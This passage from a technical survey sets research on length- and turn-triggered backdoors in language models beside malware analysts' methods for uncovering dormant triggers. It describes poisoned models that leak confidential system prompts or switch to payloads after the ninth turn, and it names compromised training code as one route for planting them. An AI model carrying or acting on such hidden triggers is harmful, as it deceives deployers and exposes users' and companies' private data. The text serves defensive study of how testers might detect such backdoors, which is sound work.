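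It is less clear whether exact triggers would be fragile in practice, because fewer honest examples would match them. Among 3,000 ordinary texts spread evenly over lengths from 1 to 1,000 tokens, about three would have any one exact length, while about 2,700 would be longer than 100 tokens. Such a dataset would therefore contain far more counterexamples to a threshold of 100 tokens than the 100 examples in the test, but almost none to an exact trigger. Wen and colleagues note that honest examples of exactly the right length are unlikely to be common, but they did not test a low threshold against as many honest examples as a large mixed dataset would contain.

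### System prompts the model had never seen

In another test with a more serious payload, the model was supposed to reveal its system prompt, which companies often want to keep private, when the user's message reached 64 tokens. Wen and colleagues gave the backdoored model system prompts that had not appeared in its training and counted a success only if the reply contained the prompt's exact text.

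The model revealed the prompt every time at 67 tokens or more. It also did so below the threshold, in 15 percent of cases at 60 tokens and 55 percent at 63.

The researchers then used random strings of letters and digits as system prompts, to check that the model was not just guessing common wording. Random strings are harder to copy, but the model still reproduced them with high accuracy once the message was long enough. The model had learned to copy whatever was in a certain place in its context, so the payload can be text that a deployer writes long after the poisoning.

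Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, and this can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Wen and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that made it leak its system prompt and fine-tuned it on the unrelated news-sorting task. The attack's success rate fell to about 40 percent. The model sorted news with 91.55 percent accuracy, against 91.68 percent for a clean model given the same training, so its accuracy on the new task gave no sign of the backdoor. This test covered one backdoor and one new task, and longer or different training might remove more or less of the backdoor.

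Wen and colleagues also tried a double condition, in which the input had to start with the meaningless string "cf" and be long enough. At first the model tended to react to the string even in short inputs, so the researchers had to change the training to make length count properly. A rare string is a much more obvious signal than length, so a model can easily learn the first half of the condition and not the second. Ordinary code avoids this problem because the programmer writes each test explicitly. The phone app in *TriggerZoo* that checks for a Russian network and for two cameras applies both tests every time.

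### Turn triggers

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, built the backdoor that counts turns. (The first author, Yiyang Lu, is not the Davis Lu who locked out his employer.) If $t$ is the number of the reply that the model is about to write, the payload should appear whenever

$$t \in \mathcal{T}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of turns chosen by the attacker. In the main experiment this set was every turn from the ninth onward. The team also tried triggers that recur every two, three or four turns.

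Chat software puts markers around each message to show who is speaking. The model can infer from these markers how far the conversation has gone, even though it isn't given the turn number.

The researchers used four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. They joined shorter conversations into dialogues of 2 to 15 turns. The backdoored models were supposed to answer normally eight times and then reply "Haha, the model is backdoored." to everything. On average, they gave that reply 98.10 percent of the time from the ninth turn onward, ranging from 96.04 percent for Llama-2-7B to 99.43 percent for the DeepSeek model.

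Before the ninth turn, 99.96 percent of replies were free of the payload. If the team scored every reply in the 100 test dialogues of each length, that figure covers 9,100 replies per model, of which about four on average contained the payload. The trigger was much more precise than in the system-prompt test, where a message four tokens too short still set off the payload 15 percent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because one turn is a much bigger step than one token and comes with visible markers.

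A backdoor that seems to respond to the turn number could be responding to input length, since the context normally grows with each turn. Lu and colleagues checked this on the DeepSeek model by varying the length of the earlier messages. At the ninth turn, the success rate was 96.90 percent when the input averaged about 1,840 tokens and 97.00 percent when it averaged about 3,880. At the eighth turn, with an average of about 3,840 tokens, 99.84 percent of replies were normal. These eighth-turn inputs were about twice as long as the shorter ninth-turn ones but almost never set off the payload, so for this model and this range of lengths, the trigger depends on the turn rather than the length.

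The effect on ordinary quality is harder to judge. Lu and colleagues report that the models kept 97.78 percent of their usefulness, averaged across two benchmarks. MMLU scores did not fall overall, but scores on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, fell by about 5 percent on average. Qwen's MT-Bench score fell from about 7.95 to 7.00. MT-Bench seems more relevant because the backdoor concerns long conversations, and a tester who used only MMLU would have missed the drop.

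A fixed joke is easy to notice, so the team also trained models to shorten their answers to one sentence from the ninth turn onward. These answers remained relevant to the question, but GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than a clean model's on a ten-point scale. A user could easily assume the model was just getting worse over a long chat, which would make this payload harder to recognise as an attack.

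In the first version of their paper, from January, Lu and colleagues reported average success of 99.52 percent in the main test and 99.19 percent on other instruction datasets. In the revised version, they report 98.10 percent in the main test and 91.73 percent on two dialogue collections that the models had not seen in training. The tests may not be the same ones, so the lower numbers do not necessarily correct the earlier ones, but the revised results show a clearer drop in success when the style of conversation changes.

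### Poisoned data and compromised training code

Wen and colleagues consider an attacker who only supplies poisoned data and does not alter the company's training software. Anyone who keeps the dataset can in principle search it for the poisoned examples, although each one may read like normal text with a wrong answer.

The attacker in the turn-trigger study alters the part of the training software that scores the model's answers and leaves the stored dataset untouched, so the model learns the wrong behaviour from clean conversations. Lu and colleagues have in mind an insider, a contractor or a compromised supplier of training software. Inspecting the data would not reveal the backdoor, but reviewing the code might, because the altered code has to work out which turn it is processing. An analyst could read the trigger condition there, as in the Michelangelo virus. After training, the condition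 remains only in the weights, and a customer who downloads the finished model never sees the code.

An attacker who controls the training software can do much more than one who can only slip in some examples, so the 98.10 percent result for turn triggers doesn't show that a data supplier could plant one. Likewise, the other study's result with 90 poisoned examples doesn't show how easily someone could tamper with training code unnoticed.

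### Short inputs and small models

The length thresholds in these experiments were very low by current standards, at 64 or 90 tokens, which is about a short paragraph. Even in the test with whole conversations, described in a later section, the behaviour mostly began between 500 and 700 tokens. Deployed models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and many products add a system prompt of well over 90 tokens before every message. If the system prompt counted towards the length, every input would meet a 90-token threshold, and the first person to try the product would see the payload.

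A hidden length trigger would therefore need a much higher threshold, and nobody seems to have published a test of one. The present results may not simply scale to higher thresholds, partly because the trigger switches on over a range of lengths. In the system-prompt test, the success rate rose from 15 to 100 percent between 60 and 67 tokens, a range about a tenth as long as the threshold itself. If that range grows in proportion to the threshold, a trigger at 100,000 tokens would switch on over some 10,000 tokens. If it stays a few tokens wide, the trigger would be almost as sharp as a length check in code. The published experiments are compatible with either, and which is true would matter considerably to a tester who samples only some lengths.

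The evidence on model size is a little better. Attack success hardly varied across a 44-fold range of sizes in the Gemma series, which gives no reason to expect larger models to be immune. But the series covers only one model family and stops at 12 billion parameters. The turn-trigger study went no higher than 8 billion parameters and 15 turns.

Neither study tested a commercial system. He and colleagues did fine-tune a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but their trigger was a written request, so their success is not evidence that length or turn triggers would work on it. They also poisoned the training data themselves, as did Wen and colleagues. None of these experiments measures how likely poisoned data from outside is to pass a company's checks and reach a released model.

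As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated either study or extended the length trigger to long contexts. Later papers have mostly treated the findings as established. Zhang and colleagues cite both studies as earlier work on attacks in conversations, and *Kerkoporta* describes the length trigger as widening the threat, but the experiments in both papers use words as triggers.

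## How malware analysts explore execution paths

A tester looking for a length trigger can give the model inputs of many lengths and hope that one activates it, much as malware analysts used to guess trigger dates. In 2007, two research groups independently published path exploration tools, which use the program's own code to choose what to try next. If the code compares today's date with 6 March, a tool can detect the comparison as the program runs and then try 6 March.

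### Labels, snapshots and rewritten inputs

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, started from a sandbox that ran Windows programs on an emulated PC and recorded their requests to the operating system. They considered running each sample on many differently configured machines instead, but most configuration changes don't affect a given program, and no reasonable collection of machines would happen to contain a particular file left by an earlier infection or receive the exact command that triggers a piece of malware.

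Their system begins by labelling inputs. The researchers chose a set of functions that give a program information about its surroundings, such as those that read the clock, a file or the network. When the program calls one of these functions, the system labels the data it returns. A separate area, the shadow memory, records which bytes carry which labels. If the program copies a labelled value, the copy gets the same label, so the system can still identify a date read from the clock after the program has moved it several times.

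When the program reaches a branch that tests a labelled value, the system saves a snapshot of the program's memory, the processor state, the labels, and the conditions the input has had to meet so far. The program then continues down whichever side the actual value selects. Once it tries to exit, crashes, or has run for 20 seconds, the system restores the most recent snapshot, changes the input so that the test comes out the other way, and resumes the program.

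The paper's first example is a program that reads a whole number $x$ and prints "ok" if $x$ is above 0 and below 2. Suppose that $x$ is 2 on the first run. It passes the first test, where the system saves a snapshot and notes that $x > 0$. It fails the second test, where the system saves another snapshot, and the program is about to exit. The system now returns to the second test and looks for a value that passes it without contradicting the first:

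$$x > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x < 2$$

Only the value 1 works, and with it the program prints "ok". The system then returns to the first test and picks 0 to make it fail.

| Start of the run | $x$ | Above 0? | Below 2? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2 | Yes | No | Exits |
| Second snapshot | 1 | Yes | Yes | Prints "ok" and exits |
| First snapshot | 0 | No | Not tested | Exits |

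No snapshots remain, so the analysis ends, and the analyst learns that the program prints "ok" when $x$ is 1. Without the note about the first test, the system could have chosen −5 at the second test, since −5 is also below 2, and wrongly reported that −5 makes the program print "ok".

The system uses the labels to find and change every copy of a value, because changing only one copy can produce behavior that could never really occur. In another example, a program reads a number, passes a copy to a function that quits unless the number is 5,384, and then prints the original. If the first run reads 0 and the system changes only the copy, the program passes the check and prints 0, although a real run that read 0 would have quit at the check.

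Programs also calculate with their inputs, for instance when they convert text to a number. Computers store the characters 0 to 9 as the codes 48 to 57, so a two-digit text with character codes $a$ and $b$ stands for the number

$$n = 10(a - 48) + (b - 48)$$

If a branch tests whether $n$ is 82, the system passes this equation to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns 56 and 50, the character codes for "8" and "2", and the system writes those characters into memory. This works only for linear relationships, which involve adding, subtracting and multiplying by constants. If the program has rearranged the bits of an input or used it to look up a value in a table, the system cannot solve for the input and leaves the other side of the branch unexplored.

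The Blaster worm needs this kind of conversion because it gets the day and month from Windows as text. It then floods a website with traffic if

$$\text{day} > 15 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{month} \ge 8$$

An ordinary sandbox run on 1 January shows no attack. Path exploration returns to the day test and changes the day to one after the 15th, then returns to the month test and changes the month to August or later, and the attack begins. Moser and colleagues describe this as an attack that starts after 15 August, but the condition they print is narrower. It is true only from the 16th to the end of each month from August to December, so it is false on 1 September. An analyst with the exact condition would notice this, but one who had only seen an attack on 20 August might not.

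### What the system found in 308 samples

The researchers tested the system on all 308 malware samples they received, which an antivirus company had collected. The samples came from 92 families and covered 18 of the 20 entries on one company's list of the most common viruses for July 2006.

Of the 308 samples, 229 read at least one labelled source. The clock and the network were the most common, with 134 samples each. Only 172 of the 229 used labelled data to decide which branch to take. Many of the others read a file just to copy it, typically copying their own program file into a system folder.

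For those 172, the researchers measured how much additional code ran compared with a single ordinary run.

| Additional code reached | Samples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 21 |
| 10–50% | 71 |
| 50–200% | 37 |
| Over 200% | 43 |

For 151 samples, about half of the set, exploring multiple paths revealed over 10 percent more code than an ordinary run. The largest gain was 3,414 percent, for the worm Plexus.B, which runs its payload only if its own file name contains "upu.exe". The sample had a different name, so the ordinary run never reached the payload, and the gain was measured against very little code.

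Extra code does not always mean extra malicious behaviour. Many samples exit if another copy of themselves is already running, and exploring that branch reveals only the exit. The Kriz virus, by contrast, becomes malicious only if a file called KRIZED.TT6 already exists. If the file is missing, the virus copies itself into the system folder and stops, so a sandbox that starts every analysis from a clean machine would record only the installation.

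The method also recovered commands from bots, which are malicious programs that wait for instructions over the network. One bot, rxBot, compares each line it receives with a series of keywords, including "getcdkeys" and "driveinfo". The system kept rxBot off the real network, reported that every connection had succeeded, and supplied random characters whenever the bot tried to read a message. It labelled those characters so that, at each comparison, it could replace them with the matching keyword and record what happened next. The researchers note that bots of the time often accepted more than 100 commands, which would take a long time to work out by hand.

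The system had 100 seconds for each sample, and 42 percent of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out. With a limit of 20 seconds per path, a sample that never exits by itself gets through only about five paths. More time would presumably have uncovered more code, but it would not have solved the underlying problem. A program with $n$ independent branches has

$$2^n$$

possible paths, so 30 branches give more than a billion. Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, in *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*, call this path explosion and argue that tools which explore many paths are therefore unlikely to run all of a program's code. In practice the malware of 2006 was far from the worst case. The system saved an average of 32 snapshots per sample within the time limit, and never more than 1,210.

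### Solving for the trigger value

The other tool from 2007 was MineSweeper, by Brumley and colleagues. The system that Moser's team built gives the program a real value and changes it later. MineSweeper instead treats the input as an unknown from the start, like $x$ in algebra, and builds up a formula for each path. If $F$ stands for the conditions on the path so far and the program reaches a branch that tests $c$, the two ways forward are

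$$F \wedge c \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \wedge \neg c$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". MineSweeper passes both formulas to a solver. If no input satisfies a formula, the path is impossible and the tool drops it. If some input does, the solver returns an example, which is the trigger value. MineSweeper then runs the program normally, intercepts its request for the date (or whatever the source is) and supplies the trigger value, so the analyst can watch the payload. Sometimes the solver runs out of time or memory, and the tool moves on to another path.

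Running every instruction on algebraic symbols instead of actual values would be very slow. MineSweeper uses symbols only for instructions that involve the trigger source and runs the rest directly with ordinary values. In the tests, no more than about 0.005 percent of instructions needed symbols.

NetSky, one of the most widespread email worms of 2004, is a good example of the result. MineSweeper found six comparisons in the variant that the researchers analysed, and together they mean that the worm attacks when

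$$\text{day} = 26 \wedge \text{month} = 2 \wedge \text{year} = 2004 \wedge (\text{hour} = 6 \vee \text{hour} = 7 \vee \text{hour} = 8)$$

where $\vee$ means "or". That is any time from 6 to 9 in the morning on 26 February 2004. Six independent comparisons would give 64 paths, but NetSky's check has only seven outcomes, because a wrong day, month or year ends it immediately, as does a matching hour. After a failed check the worm loops back and reads the clock again, so a tool could follow it round forever. MineSweeper puts further rounds of a loop at the back of the queue, behind branches it has not tried yet.

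Brumley's team tested MineSweeper on four programs.

| Program | Trigger source | Time | Branches that depend on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | Clock | 28 minutes | 11 |
| NetSky | Clock | 9 minutes | 6 |
| Perfect Keylogger | Title of the current window | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Tribe Flood Network | Network messages | 21 minutes | 14 |

MineSweeper also analyzed MyDoom, another email worm. It recovered two dates on which MyDoom attacks websites, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date on which it stops spreading, 12 February. These matched the dates published by the security company Symantec. NetSky and MyDoom were both packed, but MineSweeper could still analyze them because it follows a program as it runs.

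Perfect Keylogger is a commercial program that records keystrokes when a window's title contains a chosen text. It searches the title letter by letter, and MineSweeper at first treated each letter as a separate branch and made very slow progress. The researchers then wrote a short description of what the standard text-search function does, so that MineSweeper could skip the function's internal steps. The two-minute time in the table comes from the run with that description. Moser's team had already solved the same problem by treating a whole text comparison as one branch.

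The test on four programs was small, and the researchers could check most of the answers against what was already known. The results show that MineSweeper can recover real triggers exactly, but not how often it would succeed on unfamiliar malware. The test on 308 samples is better evidence that hidden code is common, although it mostly counted code and did not check each trigger.

MineSweeper's solver could handle bit operations and other non-linear formulas that the system from Moser's team could not. Encryption remained an obstacle for later tools. In *Identifying Behavior Dispatchers for Malware Analysis*, Park, Sahin and colleagues describe malware called Dexter, which decrypts and verifies each message from its server before comparing it with a list of commands such as "update" and "download". Exploration that begins where the message arrives gets stuck in the decryption.

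Park and colleagues therefore built a tool that looks for the list of comparisons and suggests starting exploration there. Its 20 highest-ranked candidates included the right place for 77.4 percent of such lists. Exploration from these places triggered 2.6 times as many malicious behaviours as the same kind of exploration without guidance. The gain depends on malware authors' tendency to put the choice between payloads in one part of the program.

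### Taking a branch without solving it

In forced execution, the tool makes the program take the other side of a branch regardless of the values in memory, so it doesn't need the solver. In the example with $x$, it could leave $x$ at 2 and override the second test, and the program would print "ok".

That is an impossible state, since no real run prints "ok" when $x$ is 2. It does no harm in such a small program, but a larger one will often crash if it enters a branch without the data it needs. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) prevents such crashes by repairing the program as it runs. When the program tries to use an invalid memory address, X-Force allocates some memory and corrects the address, along with any others calculated from it. The team acknowledges that X-Force can explore paths that no input would produce, and that exploring every path is impractical. X-Force usually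 overrides only a few branches in each run and lets the others execute normally.

The method can still reveal a great deal. One of the team's ten malware samples, dg003.exe, received commands from a server that had already shut down. It also decrypted those commands with a private algorithm, so the researchers considered it infeasible to solve for a valid one. In about five hours and 800 runs, X-Force exposed several functions that an earlier investigation had missed, including one that deletes every file on the hard disk.

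The researchers learned what dg003.exe could do without learning which message would trigger that behavior. That is probably enough for someone deciding whether to remove the program from a network, but forced execution does not check whether a given condition could ever arise.

### Changing the computer's answers

More recent work borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by giving it many varied inputs and observing the results. *PFUZZER* (Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, 2025) changes the information a program receives about the computer, without altering the program's branches. When the program looks for a file, for example, the tool can let the request proceed normally, make it fail, or provide a dummy file. It runs the program many times, keeps the sets of responses that produced new behaviour or reached new code, and varies those further.

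The tool only uses answers that a real computer could give, so an analyst can set up such a computer and reproduce the behaviour. This avoids the impossible states that forced execution can produce. The tool also doesn't have to analyse the calculation between an answer and a branch, because it only observes the outcome.

The team tested PFUZZER on 1,078 Windows samples, with a limit of ten minutes each. In 457 of them (42.39 percent), it found conspicuous activity that an ordinary run had not shown. Of those 457, 146 had shown no conspicuous activity in the ordinary run. For samples with new activity, the researchers repeated the ordinary run for eight minutes to check that the first one had not been too short.

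The team picked these samples from a collection of 315,231 partly because they showed signs of examining their surroundings, so the figures do not measure how common such behaviour is in malware generally. Another 25.69 percent of the samples gave no clear result. Most of those either did not start properly or needed something the test did not supply, such as a file or a user filling in a form.

Bottura and colleagues say that the tool may struggle when malware checks for one very specific value, such as a particular username. A date condition as narrow as NetSky's would probably cause similar trouble. MineSweeper needed only six comparisons to find the right morning in 2004, but a tool that varies its answers without reading the comparisons can find it only by luck.

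Botacin, in *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*, compared several of these techniques on about 21,000 Windows samples collected from infected users' computers between 2012 and 2020. Simply running each sample ten times produced some variation in 62 percent of them, but never revealed a different malicious purpose. Changing the results of the functions a program calls worked better, and worked best when the tool changed about one in five. Changing all of them mostly produced the same error messages repeatedly.

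Forced execution found the most distinct paths, with an average of 7.6 per sample after 1,024 runs. After 300 runs, fuzzing had found 2.4 and forced execution only 2.1. Forced execution's lead therefore came from a much longer search, and the study does not report how many paths fuzzing would have found in a search that long.

The methods that rely on a solver did badly. Pure symbolic execution, which works through the code as algebra without running it, gave no significant result for 88.5 percent of the samples. Combining it with ordinary execution, as MineSweeper does, hardly helped, and the study's summary lists a 10 percent success rate for both. One reason is that the general-purpose tools in the study originally supported less than 1 percent of the Windows functions that the samples called. The results suggest that solving for triggers still takes a lot of preparation and that analysts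 can't yet apply it to malware in bulk. They are not a failed replication of the MineSweeper experiment, because Botacin did not rebuild the published systems.

### What path exploration needs

The tools from 2007 find a hidden payload and the condition that triggers it, and to do both they need five things.

1. **A named trigger source.** Someone has to decide which inputs the tool should follow. Windows makes this manageable because programs normally get the date, a file or a message through documented functions. Moser's team chose its list from experience and from talking to malware analysts. MineSweeper can also point out the functions that a program uses and let the analyst choose, and it identified the right source in all four tests.

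2. **A visible branch.** The tool needs to see a definite place where the program goes one way or the other depending on the input. A program can also use the date to calculate the address of its next instruction, without comparing the date with anything. MineSweeper did not handle such jumps, although its developers thought they could add them.

3. **A solvable condition.** The tool must be able to work back from the side of the branch it wants to an input that leads there. Forced execution does without this and gives up knowledge of the trigger in return. PFUZZER replaces the solver with repeated trials, which suits conditions that many answers would satisfy.

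4. **The ability to rewind.** Moser's system restored a snapshot in about 4 milliseconds, and MineSweeper ran the program again from the beginning. Anything outside the program that it has affected must also return to its earlier state. A remote server will not do this. If the program goes back and sends the same data again, the server receives it twice and the connection usually breaks, which is why Moser's team simulated the network.

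5. **A recognisable payload.** The tool, or the person using it, needs a way to tell that a new path contains something malicious. People who search for ordinary bugs can look for crashes, but Botacin found no agreed equivalent for malware. In one of the samples in that study, the amount of code reached almost doubled several times without any new behaviour, because the extra code only handled errors. Milani Comparetti and colleagues wrote descriptions of nine kinds of malicious activity for their own system. They could count any outgoing email as spam, for instance, because nobody was using the computer in their sandbox and a harmless program would have had little reason to send any.

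## Whether a language model has paths to explore

Path exploration needs a place in the program where the input decides which instructions run next. NetSky's date check has six such places. A Transformer has none for length. Given two texts of 80 tokens, it performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order, whatever the texts are about. A text of 100 tokens takes more of them, because there are more tokens to process, but no instruction compares the length with 90. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, do make choices along the way. The four models that Wen and colleagues tested are not of this kind.)

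The software that runs a model does contain branches, such as one that stops when the reply is complete, but they are the same for a clean model and a backdoored one. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed that such code reveals little about what a network does. For most of the neural networks tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons, the small units whose outputs make up the network's calculation.

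Malware can also use a trigger without a conditional branch. *Representing and Reasoning about Dynamic Code* (Bartels, Stephens and Debray, 2019) describes a trigger that a program computes by arithmetic instead of testing in a conditional jump. Tools that track branches miss this kind of trigger.

Arithmetic can imitate a branch quite well. As a simplified picture, suppose that a model's output is

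$$\text{output} = (1 - s) \times \text{ordinary answer} + s \times \text{payload}$$

where $s$ is a number that the model computes from its input. If $s$ is close to 0 for short texts and close to 1 for long ones, the behaviour switches with length, yet every input goes through the whole formula and no instruction is skipped. A tool that waits for the program to turn left or right has nothing to record.

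### What the backdoor responds to

Length could affect a model through the tokens' position numbers, the distances between tokens, the number of tokens, or the size of the block of data that the software passes to the model. The backdoor might instead depend on how the text is written, since long news stories may be written differently from short ones.

Wen and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities on one backdoored model, a Gemma-3-4B that labels any news story of 90 or more tokens "World". They first estimated how much each token contributed to the answer. In a model triggered by the string "cf", that string got most of the credit. In the length-triggered model, the credit went to the tokens around and after the 90-token mark, regardless of which words were there. The researchers treat this as just a hint, because such estimates show only correlation.

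The more informative tests changed the position numbers and left the words alone. Gemma uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the internal values for each token by an angle that depends on its position. When attention compares two tokens, at positions $m$ and $n$, the effect of position depends only on the difference $m - n$. Adding 80 to every position therefore changes nothing:

$$(m + 80) - (n + 80) = m - n$$

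Multiplying every position by 3 triples every distance. The researchers did both to stories of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold.

| Change to the positions | First-to-last distance in a 60-token story | Answered "World" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 24.2% |
| All shifted by 40 | 59 | 24.2% |
| All shifted by 80 | 59 | 24.2% |
| Spacing doubled | 118 | 81.7% |
| Spacing tripled | 177 | 100% |

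The model answered "World" 24.2 percent of the time when the backdoor was inactive. It answered "World" for every unaltered story of 95 tokens or more.

The spacing test changed only how far apart the tokens appeared to be. Because the stories were short and their wording did not change, the result rules out the most mundane explanation, that the model had learned to recognise the style of long articles. It also shows that the number of tokens need not reach 90, because no story had more than 60.

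Another test, which used padding, showed that the physical size of the input is not the trigger. Software that processes several texts together often pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which a mask excludes from attention. Stories of 50 tokens got the answer "World" 26.7 percent of the time, and adding 50 masked dummy tokens before or after the story did not change that figure. Different stories with 100 real tokens got that answer 100 percent of the time.

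The padding and shifting results were almost inevitable, because rotary encoding leaves attention almost unchanged by a uniform shift and masked tokens are supposed to have no influence. These tests were worth running to confirm that the model works as designed, but the spacing test provides most of the evidence for the argument.

The unusual spacing in that test may have raised the rate without the backdoor. A distance of 177 tokens is normal for Gemma, which handles far longer texts, but each token in a normal text has a neighbour one position away, and no token in the stretched stories does. Gemma had presumably never processed such a text in training. A classifier given unfamiliar input can default to one label, and if that label happened to be "World", the rate would have risen even if the backdoor had no effect. The obvious check is to run a clean model on the same stretched stories,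 but the published table of results does not include this comparison.

The numbers fit the backdoor explanation reasonably well. A 90-token story has a first-to-last distance of 89. Doubling the spacing takes stories of 46 tokens or more past that distance, and tripling takes all but the 30-token ones past it. If the lengths were spread evenly from 30 to 60 and the backdoor switched on at exactly 89, about 61 percent of the doubled stories should have got the answer "World", including those that would have got it anyway. The measured figure is higher, at 81.7 percent, perhaps because most of the stories were closer to 60 tokens than to 30, or because the backdoor starts to act somewhat below 89. But more stretching would probably also cause more confusion, so the fit doesn't rule out confusion as the explanation.

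In the last experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether Gemma's internal values contain information about a story's length. At each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, they trained a simple classifier called a probe on these values to distinguish stories of at least 90 tokens from stories of at most 65, with 100 of each. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random long story above a random short one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

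In the early layers, the probe easily separated long stories from short ones in both the clean and backdoored models. In the clean model, its score fell to 0.90 by layer 34, as the calculation narrowed to the story's topic. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 throughout. The backdoored model's final layers must carry some information about length, because they hold the answer and the answer now depends on length. But the answer alone would give a score of only about 0.88, since a quarter of the short stories are also labelled "World". So the backdoored model seems to keep more information about length than its answer requires.

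The clean model's 0.90 is the more discouraging figure for a tester, because it means that finding length information inside a model is not evidence of a backdoor, just as finding a call to the clock is not evidence of a time bomb. The two models differed in how much of the signal survived to the end, and the researchers could see that only because they had a clean model trained on the same task. The probe also skipped lengths from 66 to 89, so it does not show that the model represents the threshold with any precision.

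### The gradual boundary

A program that tests whether a length is at least 64 gets a yes or no. The model in the system-prompt test had the same threshold but switched over gradually.

| Length in tokens | Exact comparison in code | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 15% |
| 61 | 0% | 35% |
| 63 | 0% | 55% |
| 65 | 100% | 75% |
| 66 | 100% | 95% |
| 67 | 100% | 100% |

Every measured rate is a multiple of 5 percent, which would fit 20 prompts at each length. If so, the 15 percent at length 60 represents three disclosures, and little can be inferred from the exact shape of the curve. The slope is still clear enough, and triggers set to an exact length behaved similarly, activating partially at one token above or below that length.

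Wen and colleagues attribute the slope to position encoding. A program can distinguish 63 from 64 exactly, but rotary encoding turns them into nearly identical angles, and calculations based on nearly identical values tend to give nearly identical results. The researchers sharpened the boundary by changing the training, but the backdoor then worked less reliably at some lengths where it had worked before, so an attacker who wants precision apparently has to give up some reliability.

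The rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't show what happens with any single prompt. Each prompt might have its own sharp switching point between 60 and 67 tokens, depending on its wording, and the average would still rise gradually.

Either way, the slope helps a tester, because it in effect widens an exact trigger into a narrow band. A tester who stops at 61 tokens would already see the model disclose the system prompt for about a third of the prompts, whereas the program would have shown nothing. A tester who sees a few odd replies at 60 tokens also has a reason to try 65. The Michelangelo virus gave no such hint, because it behaved the same on 5 March as in July.

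This help is available only near the threshold, though, and in this experiment it extended just a few tokens below it. It also depends on the tester noticing a payload that appears in a minority of replies. This is easy when the payload is the exact text of a system prompt and much harder when it is a slightly worse answer.

### Coverage without branches

Software testers knew that tests could miss a branch of a program well before anyone published a length trigger. They usually judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run, because code that is never run may contain undetected faults. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program whose faulty part runs only if the input is one particular number, which random testing would almost never produce. A logic bomb has the same structure, although Pei and colleagues were writing about accidental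 bugs.

Code coverage is useless for a neural network if one input reaches all of it, so they proposed a replacement, neuron coverage:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. The reasoning is that a neuron with a low output has little influence on the neurons after it, so a test that leaves its output low has not really checked what the neuron does.

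Their tool, DeepXplore, takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until the networks disagree, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It chooses the alterations by computing how each small change to the input would affect the outputs. This method works because a network's calculation is mostly smooth, and it has no equivalent for ordinary machine code. In one case, a driving network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but towards the guardrail on a slightly darker version. Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of such errors, on average one per second for each network on a laptop. Its tests also reached 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

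The tool finds errors, but covering neurons may not be the reason. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* and found that increasing neuron coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the network's predictions towards certain answers.

Most of this work concerned networks that classify images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, asked whether the measures do any better on Transformers that process text, the largest of them a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. They compared seven coverage measures, some of which count single neurons, while others measure how neurons vary together within or across layers. They left out the measures closest to path exploration, which count combinations of neuron states along a route through the network,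 because the computation required grows exponentially.

In the most relevant test, the researchers altered ordinary texts at random and separated those that made the model err from those that did not. Both groups raised coverage because both were new to the model, but the error-causing texts raised it by only 0.32 percent more. The measures did respond to variety. Coverage changed as it should in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure when the texts were more diverse, and in 30 of 33 when they were spread more evenly over the categories. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests slightly increased the yield of error-causing texts, by 4.56 percent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 percent according to its introduction.

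*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is more favourable. It found marked differences in neuron coverage between normal questions and jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules, and it proposes using these differences to detect jailbreak attempts as they arrive. However, jailbreak prompts are often unusual texts, while the inputs that activate a length trigger can be ordinary text.

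Neuron coverage can also fail to reveal that long inputs are untested, because a Transformer applies the same neurons to every token, whatever its position. A large and varied set of short texts could activate nearly all of them without testing any long input. Ren and colleagues cut their texts off at 128 tokens, or 256 for one dataset, which was sensible for their purpose. If a backdoored model had a neuron that became active only beyond the length threshold, it would show up as uncovered, but so would any other neuron that the tests had not activated. Nobody has shown that length triggers depend on such a neuron.

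### Solving for an input

The solver is the other half of path exploration, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks as well. Concolic testing alternates between running a program on concrete values and solving equations to find new values, much as MineSweeper does.

They found their counterpart to a branch in the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each neuron:

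$$\text{ReLU}(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this kind of network, each neuron compares a value with zero. An input switches some neurons on and others off, and the researchers treat this pattern as the equivalent of an execution path. While the pattern stays fixed, everything the network computes is linear, so a standard method can find the smallest change to the input that would switch a chosen neuron. The system that Moser and colleagues built for malware also relied on linearity, since it solved only linear conditions.

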